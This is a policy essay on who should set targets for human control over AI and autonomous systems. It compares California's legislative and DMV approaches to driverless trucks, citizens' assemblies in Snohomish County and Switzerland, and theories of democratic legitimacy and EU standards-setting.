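The Legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, in August 2024. *California AB 2286 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)* (AGORA, 2024) required a trained human safety operator to be physically present whenever a heavy autonomous vehicle used a public road, even for testing. By 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, the department would report on safety and jobs and recommend whether to keep the requirement. The Legislature would then hold a hearing. The department could not issue a permit for driverless deployment until a year after the hearing, and then only if the Legislature and the governor expressly agreed.

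If the department had used all the time it was allowed, no driverless truck could have entered commercial service before 2031. The report also depended on funding from the Legislature. Without that money, there would have been no report, hearing or permit. Inaction at any stage would have meant that trucks still needed a person on board.

The committee's analyst wrote that the Legislature had to choose between trusting the DMV to decide when a heavy vehicle can operate without a person and having a say in when that moment arrives, "if it ever does". The analysis gives several reasons to distrust the department, which had often given companies more freedom within weeks of serious incidents. The DMV took 24 days to suspend the permit of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after a Cruise car drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, and it acted only after learning that the company hadn't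 at first shown it the whole video.

Opponents answered that the department and the highway patrol were experienced regulators and had already started work on truck rules. They saw no reason to interrupt that work with a fixed requirement for a human driver.

Newsom vetoed this bill too. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. (A rule for one state couldn't stop companies from developing driverless trucks in Texas.) He also cited the department's new draft rules, which would have restricted the trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. He wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments but that the bill's backers hadn't accepted them.

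The final rules took effect in stages after their approval on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for commercial deployment. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times the figure for light vehicles. Companies may drive up to 400,000 miles in other jurisdictions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Each company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

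So the department did set a level of human control, but a different one from the Legislature's.

| | AB 2286, vetoed in 2024 | DMV rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the truck | Always, including in tests | During the first testing phase |
| Condition for commercial use without a driver | A report, a hearing, at least a year's wait and a political decision | A million test miles, a safety case and a permit |
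| Who gives the final approval | The Legislature and the governor | The department |
| Grounds for the decision | Safety, jobs and other effects | Mainly safety |

Neither figure has a strong scientific basis. The committee's analysis cites a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles for US driving in 2013, or about 0.8 injuries per million test miles. If injuries occur independently of each other, a system exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 46% chance of completing a million miles without one, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 21% chance. The safer system would therefore be only about twice as likely to finish with a clean record. This calculation is rough, since trucks differ from cars and a safety driver would prevent some crashes during the first half-million miles. The safety case is there partly because test miles alone can't show whether a system is safe.

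The five years in the Legislature's bill are no easier to derive. Because the bill banned driverless testing, the report meant to inform the Legislature's decision would have contained no driverless data from California. Lawmakers would have had to rely on tests with a person on board or on evidence from elsewhere.

The two sides also disagreed about what to record. AB 2286 would have required yearly reports of disengagements, which include cases where a test driver has to take over for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped disengagement reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers only when the driving system malfunctions or degrades. They also supply new data on hard braking and stranded vehicles, which may well be more useful for judging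 safety. But even with the routine takeovers included, the old reports gave some indication of how often the vehicles still needed people.

The draft rules that Newsom had cited as reassurance would have kept driverless trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The final rules are looser in this respect. They restrict the trucks on local roads with limits of 25 or less, but even there a truck may take a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres.

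Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* reported the union's argument that such a sweeping change should be decided in the Legislature, "out in the open". Teamsters California sued the department in August, accusing it of using a shortcut meant for rules with a first-year economic impact of less than $50 million (Teamsters California, 2026). Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the department estimated the cost at $5.8 million and thought job losses unlikely. The union estimated almost $576 million, including indirect costs, and warned that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs.

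The sides disagree partly because they considered different periods. Few drivers will lose their jobs in the first year of testing, but many might over 20 years. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits that month, and that a days-old lawsuit didn't delay them.

### Lawmakers as target-setters

Elected lawmakers have to answer for the targets they choose. Voters can look up how members of the Assembly voted on AB 316 and remove them for it, but nobody directly faces an election over the figure of 500,000 miles.

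But Newsom was elected too, so the dispute was not simply between elected lawmakers and unelected officials. In 2012, the Legislature needed only an ordinary majority and a governor's signature to give the DMV its power. To take part of that power back, it needed another governor's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The votes for AB 316 exceeded two-thirds, yet the Legislature let the veto stand. Some members may have found it easy to support a bill they expected the governor to veto. Others may have wanted the requirement but not a fight with their own party's governor.

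Elections also give unclear evidence of what voters think about any single target. Teamsters California reported that Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, had committed to reversing the truck rules. He won in November 2026, but CBS News (2026) describes a race about living costs, housing, energy and relations with the federal government, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on trucks. The union also cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. The poll is more direct evidence, though the union is a party to the dispute and chose to publicise it.

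If Becerra keeps the commitment, he could support a new bill or have the department rewrite its rules. The last rewrite took 20 months from the first draft to approval.

Bargaining can help a legislature reach a target that more people accept, but it can also leave the target's purpose unclear. AB 2286 listed public safety, job security and infrastructure among its aims, and most of its registered supporters were unions. If driverless trucks turned out to be twice as safe as human drivers, legislators should drop a requirement meant only for safety, but they might keep one meant to protect jobs. The bill didn't rank its aims, so legislators would have had to argue about them again at the later vote.

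In California, the bargaining also failed twice, and each time the decision stayed with the department. The European two-person rule became law, but with the exception for police and border authorities. Governments that wanted to use the technology probably found the rule easier to accept with that exception. Two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a precise requirement has a better chance of becoming law when it covers little or exempts powerful users.

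The best reason to involve the Legislature is that the question goes beyond safety. Lawmakers can consider a public preference for human drivers and the loss of a large occupation, while an agency that must approve a safe vehicle can't give either much weight. Newsom chose to deal with jobs separately, through the labour agency. This might be the better policy if the aim is to protect drivers' incomes, which the state could do without requiring human drivers. It does less for people who value human control of an 80,000-pound vehicle for its own sake.

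Legislatures are weaker on technical detail. California's Department of Finance argued that the DMV had gained significant policy expertise from five years of work with light vehicles, and that a statute might not be the best way to regulate heavy ones. The committee's analysis of AB 2286, which names a single author, attributes Newsom's first veto to "Governor Brown" and breaks off mid-sentence while describing a study of braking technology. Yet the same analyst found a gap in the DMV's reporting rules. Companies with deployment permits didn't have to report disengagements, so San Francisco officials learned of stalled robotaxis through emergency calls. The analyst needed only careful reading to find that gap, but working out a better test than 500,000 miles would take engineers and statisticians. The bill left that work to the DMV and outside experts.

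## What have citizens' assemblies decided about human control of AI?

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, also called sortition, so that the group resembles the wider population. Americans often call such a group a civic assembly, and small versions may be called citizens' juries.

Citizens' assemblies in French-speaking Switzerland, in November 2025, and Snohomish County, Washington, in May and June 2026, considered AI. Members of both wanted people, not AI systems, to make decisions. The Washington assembly turned this into some fairly strict rules, while the Swiss one left it as a principle.

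### From lottery to vote

Organisers invite far more people than they need. The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, according to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days.

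The organisers drew 40 people from the 177 volunteers, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match the population more closely in age, sex, education and politics. A plain lottery would probably have produced too many graduates and too few people on the political right.

| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
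| With a university education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From Vaud, the canton where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

One person makes up 2.5% of a group of 40, so the last column could never match a target exactly. More importantly, organisers can only correct for traits they have measured. About 2.5% of the people invited in Switzerland volunteered, and they may well care more about AI than people of the same age, education and politics who did not.

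Once the assembly meets, members hear from experts and question them. They spend much of the remaining time in small groups, where facilitators keep the discussion on topic and try to give everyone a chance to speak. In Snohomish, members sat at tables of eight and sometimes talked in pairs first, because not everyone is ready to speak in front of a large group. Members then write proposals, comment on each other's drafts and vote.

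### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. Its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a civic assembly to help write rules for the county government's use of AI, according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly with money from five foundations.

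Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Accounts of the assembly's size differ. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts it at 40 people. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* gives the most detailed count. Civic Genius selected 40 residents, 32 came on the first day and 29 were there to finalise the recommendations. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

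On the first of three weekends, specialists in technology, law and government gave presentations. Members also read a list of the AI tools the county already used, which surprised some of them. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* describes one tool, Cora, which helps emergency operators work out what to ask callers. People still answer the calls, but members worried that AI could eventually replace the operators. On the second weekend they acted out that scenario, with one member playing a caller whose AI operator doesn't recognize how serious a heart attack is.

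The members wrote their ideas on sheets around the room, and others added comments. On the last day they voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 reached it, according to Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*. These bear most directly on human control:

- Humans should always make the final decisions.
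- If an algorithm's outcome has an adverse impact on a resident, a county employee should manually verify it and the resident should be able to appeal.
- The county should audit each AI system as often as its risk class requires.
- The county should create a "human oversight board" made up of independent technical experts, community members and county employees.

The first two are human-control targets of 100%, although neither states a figure. Their effects would be quite different. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 applications for a housing grant and refuses 3,000. Verifying every refusal at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. If a person had to make the final decision on every application, the 7,000 approvals would take more than 1,100 additional hours at the same pace. An approval can also harm someone, for example if the grant fund runs out before the next applicant's turn.

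It is also unclear which decisions "always" covers. Presumably nobody wants a county employee to confirm every decision a spam filter makes. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* gives a narrower version that would be easier to apply, in which AI should not be the only decision-maker where residents' rights or benefits are at stake. But Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, wrote the article with the help of AI, so its summary is weak evidence of what members agreed.

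Cora already complies with even the broad version, because a human operator makes every decision on a call. But the tool influences which questions the operator asks, and so what the operator knows when deciding. A rule about final decisions doesn't limit this influence, which is close to what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control.

### Stopping a system at 15% or 5%

One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using an AI system if an audit finds an error rate above 15%. Other members thought this was too lenient and preferred a limit closer to 5%. The approved recommendations that KNKX, Sanford, and Barrett and Greene describe include audits but no maximum error rate.

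Unlike a rule about who decides, a limit like this lets an AI system keep its role while it performs well and returns the work to people when it doesn't. A system that gets 10% of cases wrong could stay in use under the 15% limit but would have to be withdrawn under the 5% limit. For 10,000 decisions a year, the 5% limit allows 500 mistakes and the 15% limit allows 1,500.

Whether a 5% limit is strict also depends on how well people do the same job. If county clerks make mistakes in 12% of cases, the limit would remove an AI system that makes mistakes in 8% and return the work to clerks who make more mistakes. Some members might still want that because they can hold a clerk responsible, while others would see it as accepting worse service for the sake of a principle.

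The members would also have needed to say what counts as an error. Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace and spoke to the assembly, recalled that members asked whether AI could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate". (His company supported the article by Barrett and Greene that quotes him.) A limit on the overall error rate can miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a system handles 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them handwritten. If it gets 40 of the handwritten claims wrong and all the others right, its overall error rate is 4%. It would meet either limit even though it got 80% of the handwritten claims wrong.

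How well the limit works depends on the size of the audit. If an auditor checks 100 random decisions and the limit is 5%, a system with a true error rate of 4% would exceed the limit by chance about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time. A larger audit would reduce both mistakes but cost more. A statistician can work out how large the audit should be once somebody has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, and residents could reasonably have a view on that.

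### One vote short

The assembly narrowly failed to approve a recommendation that AI should help county employees with their work and not become a way of "replacing an entire department or position class". It got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than it needed.

Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself as very much against AI, told KNKX there had been a lot of debate. She said the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while paying for an AI system that did all their work. So members' general attitudes toward AI don't fully explain the result.

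For anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, this may have been the most important proposal. The rule about final decisions wouldn't stop the county from cutting a department of 40 people to one person who approves whatever the AI system suggests. The failed proposal addressed the loss of the other 39 jobs, although "replacing an entire department" might not cover a department with one person left.

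The difference between 79% and 80% is weak evidence of what residents would want. Suppose 85% of the county's residents would back a proposal after going through the same process. A random group of 29 would reject it about 26% of the time under the 80% rule. A proposal with 70% support would pass about 9% of the time. Balancing the group might reduce this variation somewhat. Smaller panels would generally vary more, and Ireland's 2024 citizens' jury on AI in health care had only 24 members.

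The final report did list proposals with between 50% and 80% as having "broad support", so the council can still take this one up.

### Complaints about scope and missing staff

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording seems to assume that the county will use AI and that efficiency is the main reason to do so. Hillary Moralez, a member, said that she had arrived hoping to stop everything but had come to understand that this wasn't an option.

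The framing didn't entirely determine the result. Civic Genius had members write their recommendations without a template. The only one with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce an AI tool.

Members had less success in changing what the assembly discussed. Rhodes complained that facilitators had been dismissive when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer and that facilitators had to focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix.

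Later that month the county council approved an emergency pause on data-centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). There is no sign that the assembly caused this, but the pause suggests that Rhodes had raised a matter well within the county's power.

The absence of county staff probably hurt the assembly's work on human control more. No county employee was on the list of speakers, and several members asked why they couldn't hear from the people they were writing policy for. Nate Nehring, one of the two councilmembers who sponsored the assembly, had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive's office kept them away to protect the independence of the process.

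That concern was reasonable, since staff may want to defend tools they chose. But staff were also most likely to know how many decisions each tool affects, how often employees overrule it and how many mistakes employees made before they had it. Without these figures, members arguing about 15% and 5% had no baseline. The organisers could have let staff answer questions as witnesses and leave before the members deliberated.

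### What the county council has done

Members presented their final report to the council on 8 July 2026. The council recognised their work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). Under the plan The Herald described in January, the council would hold public hearings and then say which proposals it would and wouldn't implement, and why.

The council doesn't seem to have adopted any of the recommendations yet. New America's advertisement for a 2 November event with both sponsoring councilmembers covers the 35 approved recommendations but doesn't mention any that the council has adopted. Four months isn't especially long for a council to write new rules, but the county can keep adding AI tools in the meantime.

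Jared Mead, the other sponsor, had told Sanford in June that the council probably couldn't adopt all the recommendations but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. He also said that most elected officials, himself included, knew little about how government was using AI. If so, the council may find it hard to judge which recommendations are practical without the information from staff that the assembly also lacked.

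### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss assembly had a much broader task. The organisers wanted to gather members' perceptions, concerns and expectations about AI and turn them into proposals for politicians and society. The 40 members met over two weekends. They spent most of the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and choosing topics, which they grouped into eight clusters. On the third day they reduced these to five issues and wrote objectives for each. They drafted and approved all their proposals on the fourth day.

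The five issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI content, and responsible practices. Human control over decisions wasn't one of them, but it appears in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' remarks at the end of the process. According to the preamble, members did not support AI making decisions in their place. They called for limits on "the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems" and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence". They also wanted everybody to be able to choose whether to use AI.

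None of the proposals turns this into a rule. Members asked for a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical criteria, a task force on cybercrime, a label for human-made work and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They didn't specify which decisions AI systems may make on their own or how many a person should check, and they gave no rate for the tax. (EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although the English version of its report lists 19.)

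The members did not give the federal office or the audit body the job of setting human-control targets, though either could set them later. An auditor that checks "ethical compliance" could interpret the preamble in many ways. For example, a hospital might argue that its doctors control a diagnostic system because they can switch it off, while a patient might think that control means a doctor looks at every scan.

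The format probably explains some of this. Members planned to keep two proposals for society and two for policymakers under each issue, and they had one day to write, debate and approve them all. That left little time for details such as which decisions need a human. The preamble also came from closing remarks made after members had chosen their issues, so the demand for control had no working group of its own.

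The organiser may also have influenced the content. EPFL's AI centre helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI. One proposal is for sustained public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. Learning more could explain this, and members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But they might not have noticed bias in the choice of topics. An assembly run by a trade union, for example, might have spent more time on who makes decisions at work.

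### Polls that ask about AI

Some exercises consult the public without asking anyone to write recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses briefing material in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method to ask people about AI agents, including in forums with AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveys people in many countries about AI without days of discussion beforehand.

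These methods can include far more people than an assembly, so chance affects the results less. They can also measure support for a specific level of human control, but only if the organisers ask about one. For example, they could describe a benefits system and ask whether a person should check 2%, 20% or all of its refusals. People filling in a questionnaire usually can't raise an idea such as an error limit themselves, as participants in Snohomish could.

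A legislator couldn't derive a human-control target from the answers to the questionnaire that preceded the Swiss assembly. 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. These answers suggest support for some kind of limit, but someone who wants strict regulation might mean a ban on AI in court or a label on chatbots.

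### Why assemblies rarely choose a number

The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies both produced many principles and new institutions. The only known numerical limit that came up was on error rates, and members disagreed about it. Where Snohomish's members set a level of human control, they chose an absolute one, with humans making every final decision and checking every harmful outcome.

Ordinary people can deal with numbers. The French government asked its climate convention, an assembly of 150 citizens, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. The assembly proposed, among other things, lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour.

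Neither AI assembly had a comparable question. Snohomish's question was narrower than the Swiss one, because it concerned a single government and its services, and the Snohomish assembly's recommendations were also more specific. This fits the idea that an assembly's question shapes its recommendations. The evidence is thin, though, because the two assemblies also differed in their length, voting rules and required format for proposals.

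Snohomish's 80% rule, which let any six of the 29 members block a proposal, may matter as much as the question. If ten members insisted on a 5% error limit and ten others refused to go below 15%, neither figure could pass. Members could support auditing each system according to its risk without agreeing on a figure, and that recommendation won more than 95% support. Standards committees probably favour general requirements for much the same reason.

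The assembly could then leave the hard choice to the oversight board. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, wanted the board to classify each system by risk and devise the strategy for audits and reports. That would let the board respond to new tools after the assembly had ended. It would also give the board considerable power over how much human control the county keeps, because a system classed as low-risk might go years without an audit. The result would depend heavily on who chose the board's members and how many were technical experts, county employees and other residents.

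An assembly that wanted to set a number itself could use a different kind of vote, in which each member writes down the highest error rate they would accept and the middle answer becomes the limit. Suppose that, of the 29 members, ten write 5%, six write 8% and thirteen write 15%. The middle answer is the fifteenth in order, which is 8%. Sixteen members want a limit of 8% or lower and nineteen want one of 8% or higher, so no other figure would beat 8% in a direct vote if members always prefer the figure closer to their own. Exaggerating wouldn't help either, because the middle answer would still be 8% if a member who wants 5% wrote 0%.

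The same method would work for setting the share of an AI system's decisions that a person should check, but the question would have to be much narrower than how a county should use AI. An example is "How many of the housing system's refusals should an employee review before they go out?" Members would also need to know what each extra review costs and how many wrong refusals it is likely to catch. Much of this information would have to come from the county staff who did not attend.

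## Which route gives a target legitimacy?

Suppose the Snohomish assembly had agreed on a number, such as a county employee reviewing 20% of the housing system's refusals. Almost none of the county's residents took part in the assembly. Whether the other residents ought to accept the number is a separate question from whether they would. Surveys can measure acceptance, but working out who ought to decide takes an argument, because people's perceptions of legitimacy can't settle that question, as the political philosopher Lafont (2020) points out in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*.

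### Participation, results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in politics and a government that responds to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) judges that process by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

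Scholars often assume that good results can make up for little participation, and that public approval can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood say that good procedure can't replace good results or public participation, although bad procedure can cast doubt on both. A standards committee could therefore publish every draft and answer every comment and still lack the right to decide how much control people keep over AI.

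The case for experts depends mainly on results. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU* describes Scharpf's view that democracies have good reasons to delegate some decisions to courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. Delegation works fairly well for a central bank because most people want low inflation and can see whether they got it.

A human-control target is harder to judge by its results. Suppose a benefits office cuts human review from 20% of refusals to 2%, and wrong refusals fall anyway because the AI system has improved. Someone who cares only about errors would call this a success, while someone who thinks every claimant deserves a human decision would call it a failure. Experts can't point to good results to justify their power to set the target until somebody settles what the target is for.

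A legislature has the strongest claim based on participation, since adult citizens can vote for its members and later vote them out. Its votes and hearings are usually public, even if the bargaining behind them isn't. But the results of legislation are less reliable. For example, the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches has a big exception for policing and border control, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

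The legitimacy of a citizens' assembly is harder to classify. Its members take part far more intensively than any voter does, but nobody else takes part. The procedure can be very good, but accountability, as Schmidt and Wood define it, involves giving information, discussing it and facing possible sanctions for misconduct. Snohomish's members wrote a report and presented it to the council, but they had no seats to lose if their advice turned out badly.

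### Lawmaking by lottery

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks people chosen by lot can represent everyone else, and would give them the power to make laws. In a symposium on her book *Open Democracy*, she says elections are optional in her model. The country could still elect its executive, but a large, randomly selected assembly would replace the elected legislature. Other citizens could put proposals to the assembly, and the whole public would vote in referendums on central issues.

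Landemore argues that elections favour unusual people, and that elected chambers around the world contain far too many wealthy, urban, educated men. A lottery gives ordinary people a much better chance of holding power. A random assembly should also hold views closer to the public's and draw on a wider range of experience, so she expects its laws to be better and easier to accept. She admits that many people turn down the invitation, which makes real assemblies less representative. But she thinks organisers can partly fix this with quotas, pay and childcare, whereas the distortions in elected chambers are larger and essentially unfixable.

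Landemore also points to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped bring about abortion reform after decades when politicians feared the Catholic Church. Christopher Achen, one of her critics in the symposium, thinks voters and politicians had already changed their minds and that the assembly was there to take the blame. Landemore replies that the assembly was necessary if the politicians couldn't act without it.

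Other critics in the symposium have objections that matter more for target-setting. Ethan Leib asks what could replace voters' power to remove their representatives. He notes that, of the 150 members of France's climate convention, 35% said they spoke only in their own name and only 22 people claimed to speak for the public. He would have members swear an oath, as jurors do, and keep some institution above them to stop serious mistakes. Daniela Cammack argues that we can assume absent citizens are content to let others decide only if they could have joined in. Elections meet that condition because anyone eligible can vote, but a lottery doesn't because people can't choose to be selected.

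Joshua Cohen questions one of Landemore's reasons for expecting good decisions. She cites a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about how diverse perspectives improve group decisions, but the theorem assumes that all members share a goal. Members who all want the fewest wrong refusals could pool what they know and find a sensible level of review. The theorem doesn't apply if some of them value a human decision for its own sake, because the group then has more than one goal.

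Landemore has two ways to include people outside the assembly. The first is rotation, which gives more people a turn over time. It achieves little at Snohomish's scale, where an assembly of 40 every year for 50 years would give each resident about a 1 in 435 chance of serving. Including most residents therefore depends on the second, the referendum, which she considers necessary for the legitimacy of the whole system. She also warns that adding lottery-chosen bodies without reducing the powers of elected ones could lead to conflict and paralysis.

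On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discussed why elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not be the only ones who decide what AI is for. This view does not imply that a citizens' assembly should have the final say.

### Lafont's objection

Lafont argues that giving an assembly the final say requires "blind deference" from everyone else. In her sense, people defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information and time to think. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Suppose 65% of an assembly wants staff to review a fifth of refusals and 35% wants them to review all of them. Lafont says outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does.

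People can defer to experts on a subject they know nothing about without deferring blindly. A resident who knows nothing about reaction times can let an engineer decide how quickly a stop button must work, because she would probably choose the same figure if she had the engineer's knowledge. She has no similar reason to expect that she would agree with an expert about whether a person should make the final decision on parole. Lafont also criticises "expertocratic shortcuts", so her objection applies to standards committees as much as to assemblies.

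Mansbridge answered that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise a body and can take the power back. Lafont replied that, by that standard, a dictatorship would be democratic as long as people could end it later. That comparison seems too harsh for an assembly that answers one narrow question, but it shows that consenting to a process is different from controlling its results.

In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) argues that there are many reasonable positions between agreeing with every law and deferring blindly. In one of his examples, a citizen accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it gives her the best chance of getting her way. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly.

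That concession seems to weaken her case against assemblies. If 70% of residents would support a target after hearing the evidence, a good random sample will usually support it too, and a randomly chosen resident will agree with the sample about 70% of the time. So a resident who doesn't know where she would stand has some reason to expect to agree with the majority. People who already know that their values are unusual have much less reason to expect this. The argument also relies on the assembly being a good sample, which is doubtful when so few of the people invited volunteer.

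André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest a more cautious use of assemblies, which Lafont mostly accepts. In their view, citizens can rely on a recommendation that confirms what they already think, but should look at the arguments themselves if they are undecided, the assembly disagrees with them, or its vote was close, say 52% to 48%. Lafont still worries about people who simply copy the assembly. If they raised support for a proposal in a referendum from 65% to 80%, opponents would face a level of public agreement that didn't really exist.

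Perhaps people trust an assembly because its members resemble them. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, in *How minipublics can help democracy*, report that people outside an assembly support it and its results more when they see the members as people like themselves. Lafont notes that respondents in the underlying study wanted members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, as well as people from the opposing camp. A truck driver might see other residents as ordinary people like her but still want drivers in the room when an assembly discusses driverless trucks.

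Elected legislatures do better on Lafont's test because voters can choose candidates whose values they share, but this advantage is smaller for AI than for taxes or abortion. Californians who cared about driverless trucks knew that Becerra had promised to reverse the rules, but few candidates anywhere have said how many refusals of benefits a person should review. On that question, voters may defer to their representatives almost blindly too. The legislature still has the better claim to choose the level, mainly because voters can find out what it chose and respond at the next election.

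### Private standards and public rights

The EU's reliance on private standards bodies raises a more specific legal worry, because their unelected committees make decisions that affect fundamental rights. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act extends the EU's product-safety system from health and safety to fundamental rights, and that its preamble names 17 rights in particular. A committee that decides how closely a person must look at a rejected job application affects the applicant's right to fair treatment, so its decision is more than an engineering judgement like how strong a ladder must be.

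The courts may not always be able to fill the gap. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. People can use it against a private company only if the right is precise enough to apply without further legislation. Lewis and colleagues list a few rights that the European Court of Justice has accepted as meeting this test, including non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial. The Court found that workers' right to information and consultation did not meet it. If an employer brings in AI management software without asking the staff, they would therefore have to rely on other laws, and perhaps on whatever the standards require.

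Standards writers also tend to keep rights out of their requirements. According to Lewis and colleagues, the rules of the main standards bodies prevent them from addressing legal compliance in the text, apart from the annex that matches a standard's clauses to the law. The bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which impose no requirements. So a standard could affect how much human control people keep without ever discussing whether they have a right to it. (Industry's large share of the committee seats adds to the worry.)

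For a long time people also had to pay to read many of these standards. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in a toy safety case that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, responded with a legal challenge. Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling documents, so Lewis and colleagues see the dispute as a threat to the present model.

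If the Commission eventually cites the human-oversight standard, the ruling should help a rejected job applicant find out what the employer's software had to allow for. But the ruling concerns harmonised standards, and the oversight document is not one yet. People can influence the text only while it is a draft, and being able to read it would not in itself give them a say in what it requires.

Private companies face the same difficulty when they write rules themselves. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions fairer and better reasoned, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

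Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that somebody holds power rightfully, which is closer to acceptance. He argues that an AI system can work well and still provoke resistance if people don't recognise the authority behind it. He advises making rules in institutions that people already regard as authoritative, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions. This favours parliaments and established regulators. In most places a citizens' assembly would be unfamiliar, so its effect on acceptance should be tested.

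### Do people accept what an assembly decides?

The most useful experiments study people who dislike a decision, because people who get the result they want tend to accept it however it was made. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish adults about a basic income of €200 a week, which the government would fund by raising taxes and replacing most other benefits. Each person said whether they supported the plan and then read an invented story in which the decision went against them.

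The story varied in two ways. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. And either there was no citizens' assembly, or an assembly gave advice that the final decision followed, or an assembly gave advice that the final decision overturned. People then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. These are the average ratings that follow from the published results:

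| | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly's advice followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Assembly's advice overturned | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

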